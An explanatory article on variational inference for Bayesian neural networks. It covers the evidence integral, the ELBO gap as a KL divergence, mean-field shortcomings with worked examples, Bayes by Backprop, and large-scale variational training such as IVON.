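# Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks: What the ELBO Gap Says About the Quality of an Approximate Posterior

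## What does a Bayesian neural network infer, and why can the answer not be computed?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a set of examples. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead infers a probability distribution over the weights. When many settings fit the examples about equally well, the distribution includes all of them, and the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain the network's prediction is. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit David MacKay and Radford Neal with developing the approach in the first half of the 1990s.

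The posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, chosen to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The quality of this approximation is hard to judge because the exact posterior is not available for comparison. The difficulty comes from a single integral, and a network with two weights is enough to show how it arises.

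### Bayes' rule for a two-weight network

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so w₁ sets the height of the network's curve and w₂ its steepness. *Bayesian Neural Networks*, an interactive tutorial, uses the same network because its posterior can be plotted in two dimensions. Let the data D be two observations, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = −1 at x = −1.

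A Bayesian treatment starts from two assumptions. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights before any data arrive; here each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the other. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the data given one particular setting of the weights; here each observation equals the network's output plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. Bayes' rule combines the two:

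p(w | D) = p(w) p(D | w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The denominator p(D) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. For the two-weight network the rule becomes

p(w₁, w₂ | D) = exp(−M) / Z, with M = 4(1 − w₁ tanh w₂)² + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

where Z is the evidence times a known constant (π², as it happens). The first term of M measures how badly the network misses the two observations, and the second penalises large weights. Anyone who has trained a network will recognise the sum: it is squared error plus weight decay, and ordinary training minimises it. Training therefore finds a highest point of the posterior. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, sets out this reading of weight decay and concedes that it "adds little new at this stage". The gain comes from keeping the rest of the distribution.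 Here are six settings of the weights, with posterior density relative to the first:

| (w₁, w₂) | output at x = 1 | output at x = 3 | M | relative density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| (2, 0.55) | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.15 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.06 |
| (1, −1) | −0.76 | −1.00 | 13.41 | 0.000005 |

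The first two rows describe the same function, because flipping both signs leaves f unchanged. The posterior therefore has two mirror-image peaks with a valley between them, a shape no single bell curve matches. Larger networks have far more of these duplicates, since swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged.

Rows three and four show what the distribution is good for. Both settings reproduce the observations almost exactly, yet at x = 3 one gives 1.20 and the other 1.86. The data do not settle which is right. The predictive distribution, the forecast for a new input x*, averages over all settings in proportion to their posterior density:

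p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws many weight settings from the posterior, runs the network once with each, and averages the outputs (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*). The more the outputs differ, the higher the uncertainty.

Nothing in the table required the evidence. It is the same number for every w, so it cancels from any comparison between two settings. But relative densities at scattered points do not give the probability of a region of weight space, and they do not give the predictive distribution either. For those the posterior has to integrate to one, and the number that makes it do so is

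p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is the probability of the data under the model before any data are observed. For the two-weight network it is about 0.093, so the log evidence is about −2.38. The evidence is also useful for comparing models. MacKay (1992) argued in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* that it automatically penalises overcomplex models. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so the observed data get only a small share.

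### Three ways of attacking the integral

The obvious way to compute an integral is to lay a grid over the space and add up the integrand's values at the grid points. With 10 points per weight, the two-weight network needs 100 evaluations of the likelihood, and a network with d weights needs 10^d. A network with one input, ten hidden units and one output has 31 weights, counting biases. At 10^18 evaluations per second, the 10^31 evaluations it needs would take about 300,000 years. Kuo and Sloan point out in *Lifting the Curse of Dimensionality* that even a coarse grid of two points per direction is impossible in 100 dimensions. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights.

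The evidence can be estimated by drawing weights from the prior and averaging their likelihoods, but the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the number of weights. The error of a plain Monte Carlo average over N random points is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the function being averaged. Kuo and Sloan stress that this rate does not depend on the dimension, but σ does. Almost every draw from the prior fits the data terribly and contributes next to nothing to the average, while a very rare draw contributes nearly everything. Suppose the data narrow each weight, independently, to about a tenth of its spread under the prior. The number of draws needed just to bring the standard error down to the size of the evidence then grows about sevenfold with each added weight, and exceeds 10^26 for 31 weights.

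That leaves algebra. When a model is linear in its weights and both prior and noise are normal, the posterior is normal too and the evidence has an exact formula. Half of the two-weight network is like this: for a fixed w₂ the output is proportional to w₁, and integrating over w₁ works out by hand. What remains is

p(D) = (1/π) ∫ φ(w₂) s^(−1/2) exp(−1/s) dw₂, with s = ¼ + 2 tanh²(w₂)

where φ is the standard normal density. Here the algebra stops, because w₂ sits inside the tanh and the integral has no known closed form. One dimension is easy to do numerically, which is how the value 0.093 comes about. The same trick on the 31-weight network removes the 11 weights of the output layer and leaves an integral over 20. On a network with several hidden layers it still removes only the last one, and the weights inside the nonlinear functions, usually the great majority, stay where they were.

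Deep linear networks are an exception because they multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinearity such as tanh in between. For these networks, *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) derives exact formulas for the evidence and the predictive distribution when the data are noiseless. The formulas still require special functions called Meijer-G functions, and deep linear networks can represent only linear relations between input and output.

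In other statistical models, the obstacle can be the number of terms in the evidence. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, work through a model that sorts n observations into K clusters. Its evidence is a sum of K^n terms, one for every way of assigning observations to clusters, and each term has a formula. The evidence of a nonlinear network does not even break down into terms with formulas.

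Brute force works for very small networks, but it reaches its limit early. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues for integrating over all the weights, using shallow networks on a simple two-class problem. MacKay won a 1993 competition to forecast a building's energy use with networks of four to eight hidden units. These were small enough for him to handle their few hundred weights directly, yet he was already using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Evaluating the evidence numerically still "proved problematic", so he ranked his models by their error on held-out data instead. An efficient general method is also unlikely to be found. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that sampling from the posterior of a neural network is in general NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that did it in polynomial time in every case would also solve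 a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Sampling and optimisation

Two general responses remain, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, divide the field along this line.

The first is to sample from the posterior without computing its evidence. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a long sequence of weight settings, each from the one before, so that the sequence visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the reference method for BNNs, treats the current weights as the position of a frictionless puck on a surface whose height is the negative log of the prior times the likelihood. It gives the puck a random push and simulates its glide in small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point, with a probability that depends on how much the puck's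 total energy has changed during the simulation, and repeats.

The procedure uses only differences in height, so the evidence cancels, as it did in the table. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, proves that the procedure leaves the target distribution unchanged, and the chain typically converges to it. But this guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely long run. A finite run can spend all its time around one peak. Each small step of the glide also needs a gradient computed from the whole data set, so large runs of HMC on networks are rare and need a lot of computation.

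The second response is variational inference. Choose a family of simple distributions, for instance normal distributions with adjustable means and variances, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. That requires a measure of closeness, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p it is

KL(q||p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] dw

or in words, the average under q of log q minus log p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the log evidence of −2.38 is in nats as well. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in the ratio of the densities.

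The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of its arguments matters. The two mirror-image peaks of the small network give a convenient example. By symmetry the posterior p puts probability 0.5 on each side. Let q put 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, and ignore everything about the distributions except these shares. Then

KL(q||p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

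KL(p||q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

If q instead puts all its mass on the first peak, KL(q||p) rises only to log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL(p||q) becomes infinite. KL(q||p) is an average over q, so a region where q has no mass adds nothing to it directly. Missing that region raises KL(q||p) only because q then has too much mass elsewhere. Variational inference uses this form, KL(q||posterior), because we can draw samples from q but cannot readily draw them from the posterior.

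KL(q||posterior) contains the log of the posterior density, which includes the intractable log evidence. Since the log evidence is the same for every q, dropping it leaves the best q unchanged. The remaining quantity is the negative ELBO, which can be used to compare candidates but doesn't show how far any of them is from the posterior. If one candidate's ELBO is 3 nats higher than another's, its KL divergence from the posterior is 3 nats smaller, but the two divergences may be 1 and 4 nats or 5,000 and 5,003.

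Running the optimiser for longer does not remove the approximation error. Blei and colleagues note that draws from sampling become exact in the limit, whereas variational inference "can only find a density close to the target". How close depends on whether the chosen family contains a density that resembles the posterior, and on whether the optimiser finds it. The finished fit therefore has an error of unknown size.

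## What is the ELBO gap?

The ELBO gap of an approximation q is the log evidence minus the ELBO. It equals the KL divergence from q to the posterior, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Write E_q for an average over weights drawn from q. By definition,

KL(q||posterior) = E_q[log q(w)] − E_q[log p(w | D)]

Bayes' rule turns the log posterior into log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting gives

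KL(q||posterior) = E_q[log q(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)] − E_q[log p(w)] + log p(D)

The log evidence comes out of the average because it is the same for every w. Moving the terms around,

log p(D) = {E_q[log p(D | w)] + E_q[log p(w)] − E_q[log q(w)]} + KL(q||posterior)

The expression in braces is the ELBO. We can estimate it by drawing weights from q, since it depends only on the likelihood, the prior and q. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. The two are equal only when q is the posterior.

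Blei and colleagues derive the bound this way and note that the original literature used Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The evidence is the average under q of the ratio p(D | w) p(w) / q(w), and the ELBO is the average under q of that ratio's log, so the ELBO is at most the log evidence. If q is the posterior, the ratio equals p(D) at every w, and the ELBO equals the log evidence. Jensen's inequality establishes the bound, but the KL derivation also gives the size of the gap.

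### The KL divergence inside the ELBO is not the gap

The last two terms in the braces combine into a KL divergence of their own, this time from q to the prior:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q||prior)

Most people meet this second form first. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) calls it the standard training objective for BNNs that put distributions on their weights. The expected log-likelihood is high when q concentrates on weights that explain the data, and the KL term penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

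It is easy to take that KL term for the gap. A recent tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), states that minimising the KL divergence between the approximating distribution and the prior maximises the ELBO. Taken literally, this would make the prior the best approximation, whatever the data. The two-weight network from the previous section shows how far apart the two divergences can be (values in nats):

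| q | KL(q‖prior) | expected log-likelihood | ELBO | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the prior | 0 | −6.03 | −6.03 | 3.65 |
| the posterior | 1.19 | −1.19 | −2.38 | 0 |

Moving q from the prior to the posterior raises the KL term by 1.19 nats and closes the gap. During training, the KL term shows how much information q has taken from the data, but not how far q is from the posterior.

### Description lengths and the first variational networks

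The objective came to neural networks from data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who must transmit the correct outputs of a training set to a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, then the corrections to its outputs. Precise weights take many bits to send, so Hinton and van Camp use noisy weights, each with a mean and a variance.

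Their "bits back" argument gives the average code length needed to send a noisy weight. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value w from q, then sends w with a code based on the prior. The length of this code is −log p(w) plus a constant for rounding. The receiver reconstructs the outputs and runs the same learning algorithm to recover q. Knowing q and w, the receiver can also work out which random bits the sender used. The sender subtracts the length of those bits, −log q(w) plus the same constant, because the message also conveys them. The average net length is KL(q||prior).

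With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.31 nats to encode. Widening the standard deviation to 0.5 reduces this to 0.82 nats. But a noisier weight makes the corrections to the network's predictions longer, so the standard deviation is chosen to minimise the total message length.

That total is the negative ELBO, apart from rounding constants. The gap is therefore the number of nats by which the message exceeds −log p(D), the length of the data under a code built from the evidence. Honkela and Valpola (2004) compare the compression and Bayesian interpretations in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* and trace the bits-back idea to Wallace in 1990.

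Hinton and van Camp used the mean-field family, which treats the weights as independent. Barber and Bishop let q be a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, so it could represent correlations between weights, in work that includes their 1998 chapter *Ensemble learning in Bayesian neural networks*. "Ensemble learning" was then the name for variational inference, and here it does not mean training several networks and averaging them.

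### What this direction of KL rewards

KL(q||posterior) does not directly penalize q for missing a region of the posterior. But it heavily penalizes q for placing mass where the posterior has almost none, because the log ratio of the two densities is very large there. The best q in a restricted family therefore stays inside regions of high posterior density, and leaves some of them out if covering them would mean also covering the low-density regions between them.

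In the two-weight network with two mirror-image peaks, the quadrants where the weights have opposite signs hold only about 1.5% of the posterior probability. A mean-field q treats the weights as independent, so if it makes each weight equally likely to be positive or negative, it puts half its mass in those quadrants. This mismatch alone adds at least 1.4 nats to the ELBO gap. A q that lies entirely in one of the same-sign quadrants leaves out the other peak, but that adds only 0.71 nats.

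Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove this in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*. Suppose the posterior is a mixture of two components that lie in opposite quadrants, with nothing in the other two. A mean-field q with mass on both components must also have mass in the empty quadrants, which makes its KL divergence to the posterior infinite. Every optimal q therefore puts all its mass on one component. If that component has weight s in the mixture, the gap is the KL divergence from q to the component plus −log s.

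The choice between components can be unstable. When each component is a product of independent distributions, mean-field inference selects the heavier one, so q is the same whether the posterior is split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Sheng and colleagues extend this result to components that overlap slightly, and bound the mass that q can place on the lighter one.

Losing a peak does not hurt predictions in the two-weight network, because both peaks describe the same functions. When the lost peak describes different functions, the approximate posterior leaves out their predictions.

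The same asymmetry makes q too narrow around the peak it does cover. For a Gaussian posterior we can calculate by how much. Let the posterior over K weights have covariance matrix S and precision matrix Λ, the inverse of S. Let q be a mean-field Gaussian with the same mean and with variances v₁, …, v_K. Then

KL(q||posterior) = ½ [Σ vᵢΛᵢᵢ − Σ log vᵢ + log|S| − K]

Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives Λᵢᵢ − 1/vᵢ = 0, so the best variance is vᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ. For a Gaussian, 1/Λᵢᵢ is the variance of weight i when all the other weights stay fixed. Its posterior variance, Sᵢᵢ, is larger whenever weight i is correlated with the others, because they can vary with it. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) prove that the mean-field variance never exceeds the true variance for a Gaussian posterior. For several non-Gaussian posteriors, they found that the mean-field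 variances were smaller on average, but not for every variable.

At the optimum Σ vᵢΛᵢᵢ equals K and cancels, which leaves a simple formula for the gap:

gap = ½ [log|S| − Σ log vᵢ]

### A worked example with K weights

The formula gives the gap exactly for a linear model adapted from *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022). The model's output is the average of its K weights, f = (1/K) Σ w_k. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K. The data are N = 10 observations of f with noise variance 1. The constant c is N divided by the noise variance, so c = 10.

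The prior variance grows with K so that f has the prior N(0, 1) for every K, since the average of K independent weights with variance K has variance K·K/K² = 1. The data depend on the weights only through f, so the evidence is also the same for every K. All these models make identical predictions under exact inference and differ only in how many weights are averaged to give f.

Up to a constant, the log posterior is

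−½ [Σ w_k²/K + c (f − ȳ)²]

where ȳ is the mean of the observations. Expanding the square shows that the precision matrix Λ has 1/K + c/K² on its diagonal and c/K² everywhere else. The mean-field variance is one over the diagonal entry:

v = 1/(1/K + c/K²) = K/(1 + c/K)

For log|S| we need the precision in each independent direction of weight space. If all the weights move together, f changes, and the precision is 1/K + K·c/K² = (1 + c)/K. In the K − 1 remaining directions some weights rise while others fall, f stays put, and the precision is only the prior's 1/K. Multiplying these together and inverting,

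log|S| = K log K − log(1 + c)

The mean-field variances contribute

Σ log vᵢ = K log K − K log(1 + c/K)

and subtracting gives

gap = ½ [K log(1 + c/K) − log(1 + c)]

The prior contributes 1 and the data contribute c to the true posterior precision of f, so its variance is 1/(1 + c) = 1/11. Under q the weights are independent, so f has variance v/K = 1/(1 + c/K). Inverting Λ gives each weight a true posterior variance of K − c/(1 + c).

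| K | gap (nats) | true variance of f | variance of f under q | true variance of a weight | variance of a weight under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.091 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 9.09 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 99.09 | 90.91 |

With one weight there are no correlations to capture, so q is exact. With ten weights, q understates the variance of each weight, 5 against 9.1, but overstates the variance of their average more than fivefold. The data pin down the sum of the weights but barely constrain any individual weight. In the true posterior, a high value of one weight goes with low values of the others, and these negative correlations keep the variance of f low. A mean-field q has no correlations, so it can reduce the variance of f only by narrowing the distribution of every weight. The fitted variance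 is a compromise that is wrong for both the individual weights and their average.

Variational inference is overconfident here about the individual weights but not about the prediction, so the common claim that it is overconfident needs qualifying. As K grows, the variance of f under q rises towards 1, its prior value, while the mean of f stays exactly right.

Minimising KL(posterior||q) instead of the usual KL(q||posterior) would match each weight's true variance, but at K = 10 it would raise the variance of f under q from 0.50 to 0.91. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the true posterior has correlations, because a mean-field q can then match at most one of three things: the variances of the weights, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance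 matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. KL(q||posterior) matches the diagonal of the precision matrix when both distributions are Gaussian.

As K goes to infinity, K log(1 + c/K) tends to c, so the gap levels off at ½ [c − log(1 + c)], or 3.80 nats. This equals the KL divergence between two normal distributions for f with the same mean and variances 1 and 1/11, so in the limit the whole gap is error in the distribution of f. At K = 10, that error accounts for 1.40 of the 2.27 nats, and the other 0.87 come from the nine directions in which the weights can move without changing f.

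The limit depends heavily on how informative the data are. Kurle and colleagues use a noise variance of 1/(2πe), about 0.059. With ten observations, c is about 171 and the limit is about 83 nats. They attribute the problem to the fact that the weights can change without changing the output.

The example also shows a risk in using the ELBO to choose between models. The evidence is identical for K = 1 and K = 100, but the best mean-field ELBO is 3.57 nats lower for K = 100. Treating the ELBO as the log evidence would give a Bayes factor of about 35 in favour of K = 1, when the true Bayes factor is 1. Blei and colleagues say that selecting models by the ELBO sometimes works in practice but isn't justified in theory.

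### The family and the optimiser

In the K-weight example the best q has a formula, so the whole gap comes from the restriction to independent weights. In a real network an optimiser has to search for q and may stop short of the best one. Let q* be the member of the family with the highest ELBO and q̂ the one that training actually returns. Then

gap(q̂) = [log p(D) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q̂)]

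The first bracket is the part of the gap due to the choice of family, and more training cannot reduce it. The second is the part due to optimisation, which a better search could remove. Neither can be negative. A larger family that contains the old one can lower the first part but never raise it, and that part is zero if the family contains the posterior. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) makes this point for statistical models of earnings, and warns that with Gaussian families the remaining gap may be substantial.

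In *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks*, Barber and Bishop fitted three Gaussians to the posterior of a regression problem with two parameters. The best Gaussian with independent weights had a KL value of 4.6, and allowing correlations reduced it to 3.9. The third Gaussian came from Laplace's method, which centres a Gaussian on a peak of the posterior and sets its covariance from the curvature there. Its KL value was 41. Their derivation drops the constant that comes from the evidence, so the differences between these values are more reliable than the values themselves. Allowing correlations lowered the KL by 0.7 nats. Laplace's Gaussian belongs to the same full-covariance family as the best fit but is 37 nats worse, because the method uses only the curvature at one point and does not maximise the ELBO.

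The optimisation part can come from stopping too early or from converging to a poor local maximum, since the ELBO generally has many. Blei and colleagues show ten runs on a clustering model, from ten random starting points, that all level off at different values. If one run ends 5 nats below another with the same family and data, its optimisation part is at least 5 nats. But runs that reach the same value may all have missed the same better solution.

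Enlarging the approximating family can shift the source of the gap from the family's limits to training. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) study targets that are mixtures of Gaussians, using a family that can represent every peak. Training can still collapse onto a few of them. In one of the two mechanisms they identify, a component's weight shrinks towards zero during training. They see similar behaviour in normalizing flows, neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one.

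A common remedy for mode collapse is annealing, which starts the optimisation on a flattened version of the target and gradually sharpens it. For a target with two Gaussian peaks, *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) proves that a suitable schedule avoids collapse even when it would otherwise be inevitable. Annealing can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from optimisation. In the two-weight network, the best mean-field q would still cover only one of the two peaks.

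Farquhar (2022) argues in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that researchers have attributed some of the optimiser's failures to the variational family. He shows that a mean-field network with three sufficiently wide layers can express essentially any predictive distribution. The family part of the gap can still be above zero, because the gap compares distributions over weights, and a q can predict well while looking nothing like the posterior. Kurle and colleagues add that maximising the ELBO is not guaranteed to find the predictive distributions the network can express.

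Farquhar attributes part of the optimiser's difficulty to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. Almost all draws from such a Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the mean, which he compares to a soap bubble. Draws from opposite sides of the shell give very different gradients, so the gradient estimates are noisy. He reduces the noise by replacing the Gaussian with a distribution whose draws fall closer to the mean.

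## How is a variational posterior fitted to a network's weights?

Most variational networks use the mean-field Gaussian family. Fitting q then means choosing two numbers for every weight, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so as to make the ELBO as high as possible. One of the ELBO's two terms is easy. If the prior gives each weight mean 0 and standard deviation s, the KL divergence from q to the prior has an exact formula:

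KL(q||prior) = Σ [log(s/σᵢ) + (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/(2s²) − ½]

The expected log-likelihood has no such formula, because the random weights pass through the network's nonlinear functions. Training has to estimate it and its gradient from samples.

### Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that fits a variational posterior to a network's weights using little more than backpropagation.

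A sampled weight is just a number, so it has no derivative with respect to the μ and σ that produced it. Reparameterisation solves this by writing the sample as w = μ + σε, where ε is the only source of randomness and comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given ε, the derivative of w is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, so the gradient passes through w to both.

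With N training examples, and minibatches (random subsets) of B examples, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each weight a starting mean μ and a number ρ, and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is positive whatever ρ is.
2. Draw an ε for each weight and compute w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with weights w on a minibatch, add up the log-likelihoods, and multiply by N/B so that the sum stands in for the whole data set.
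4. Subtract the KL formula above. The result is a noisy estimate of the ELBO.
5. Let G be the gradient of the scaled negative log-likelihood with respect to w, which backpropagation supplies. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients:

∂/∂μ = G + μ/s²

∂/∂ρ = (Gε + σ/s² − 1/σ) / (1 + exp(−ρ))

6. Go back to step 2 with a new minibatch and a new ε.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x) shows how noisy step 4 is, even when the minibatch is the full data set. Let q have means (1, 1) and standard deviations (0.5, 0.5). Its KL divergence from the prior is 1.64 nats and its ELBO is −3.26, which is 0.88 below the log evidence of −2.38. Here are two possible draws:

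| ε for both weights | sampled weights | log-likelihood | ELBO estimate | effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (1.2, 1.2) | −0.45 | −2.09 | means fall, σ rises |
| −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.82 | −4.45 | means rise, σ falls |

The draws give gradients in opposite directions, and only the average over many draws points uphill on the ELBO. The first ELBO estimate is higher than the log evidence, which is possible because the bound holds for the average, not for a single draw. A reported ELBO is therefore unreliable unless it is averaged over many draws.

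Minibatches also add noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs, a minibatch of 256 makes N/B about 4,700, and this factor multiplies any sampling error in those 256 images.

Blundell and colleagues also estimated the KL term by sampling, which adds a third source of noise but allows priors for which the term has no closed form. In their tests, using the closed form did neither better nor worse. Their preferred prior mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, under which many weights are likely to be close to zero. Letting the optimiser adjust the prior made the results worse. The prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it settled around the poor initial weights and then kept the weights near those values.

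They also spread the KL term unevenly over the minibatches of an epoch (one pass through the data), with about half going to the first minibatch, a quarter to the second, and so on. The shares add up to one, so the target is still the ordinary ELBO. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it did about as well as dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

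### Less noise per step

In the algorithm above, every example in a minibatch uses the same sampled weights, so a bad draw affects all of them and a larger minibatch doesn't average it out. Kingma, Salimans and Welling addressed this in 2015 with the local reparameterisation trick. A unit in a fully connected layer multiplies each input aⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. When the weights are independent Gaussians, that sum is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aⱼμⱼ and variance Σ aⱼ²σⱼ². One can therefore draw a separate sum for each example without sampling the weights. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, this takes 400 random numbers per example, compared with 160,000 for drawing separate weights.

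Lower gradient noise makes the search easier but doesn't change which q is best. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on MNIST. Bayes by Backprop, run with the Adam optimiser, had an error rate of 2.48%, and local reparameterisation had 2.42%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

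Another method avoids sampling by passing a mean and a covariance through the network layer by layer, treating each layer's output as Gaussian. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for the mean and covariance after a single layer with several common nonlinear functions. In deeper networks the Gaussian assumption introduces errors, and they construct a small example in which those errors grow without limit. An ELBO computed this way has no sampling noise, but it can be above or below its true value, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

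### Natural gradients

A plain gradient step treats a change of 0.1 in a mean as equally large whether σ is 0.01 or 10, although in the one case q moves somewhere completely different and in the other it hardly changes. Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes q as a distribution. For a mean-field Gaussian this leads to updates much like Adam's, with a running estimate h of the loss's curvature for each weight:

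μ ← μ − α (g + δμ) / (h + δ)

σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here α is the step size, g is a running average of the gradient, δ is the strength of weight decay, and λ is normally the number of training examples N. When λ = N, λh is the curvature that the data contribute and λδ is the precision of the prior, so the variance is the same as in the Gaussian calculation of the previous section, and is too small.

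The methods differ in how they estimate h. VOGN, which Osawa and colleagues scaled up to ImageNet in 2019, averages the squared gradients of individual examples. Deep learning software normally returns only the gradient of the whole minibatch, so getting the individual gradients roughly doubles the computation.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), which estimates the curvature as ĝ(w − μ)/σ². Here ĝ is the minibatch gradient at weights w sampled from the Gaussian posterior q, which has mean μ and variance σ². For a quadratic loss aw²/2, the gradient is aw, and the average of aw(w − μ) under q is aσ², so dividing by σ² gives the curvature a. A single estimate can be negative, which could make the variance negative, so IVON adds a correction that keeps its running curvature estimate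 h positive.

### The largest networks

Most of the large variational networks were trained with IVON. Shen and colleagues used it to train language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens (word fragments), the largest with 773 million weights. They report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) trains the smallest of these models again with a variant of IVON that corrects the noise in the gradients. The variant reaches lower perplexity than plain IVON, but using the same amount of computation to triple the batch size gives about the same improvement.

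For models with more than a billion weights, researchers fine-tune existing models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) freeze the roughly three billion weights of Llama-3.2-3B and put a distribution only on small added matrices called LoRA adapters. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) fine-tune two seven-billion-weight models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They sample four settings of the weights per step to generate more varied solutions.

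| work | network | what was trained | result against the usual optimiser | extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | ResNet-50, 26 million weights | everything, on ImageNet | 77.5% accuracy against 75.2% (AdamW) and 76.6% (SGD) | almost none |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2, 773 million | everything, from scratch | perplexity 12.6 against 13.0 | 19–23% on the two smaller models |
| Cong and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | adapters only | 80.8% accuracy against 79.5% | little |
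| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Olmo-3, 7 billion | fine-tuning | 44.0% on mathematics tests against 43.0% | about 50% |

Other measurements of the overhead are lower. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports about 1%, and *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports 0.8% to 4.2%, increasing with model size.

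The accuracy gains are small but fairly consistent, and calibration improves more. On ImageNet, averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks gave a calibration error of 0.022, compared with 0.066 for AdamW. These figures describe the predictions, but they don't measure how close q is to the posterior.

The seven-billion-weight results are even harder to interpret as Bayesian inference. The training loss there is a reward, not a likelihood, so the model has no marginal likelihood and the ELBO gap is undefined. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also found that after a preliminary round of ordinary supervised training on about two million examples, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates had moved more than a tenth away from their initial constant. The width of q at that point therefore mostly reflected a setting the researchers had chosen, not what the network had learned from the data. The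 learned widths were still of some use, because fixed noise of the same overall size did worse in the reinforcement learning that followed.

That starting constant also matters a great deal in small networks. When Shen and colleagues varied it for a small ten-class image classifier, a value of 0.001 left the network at chance, about 10% accuracy, while 0.5 gave 92.7%. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network of 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search over IVON's settings.

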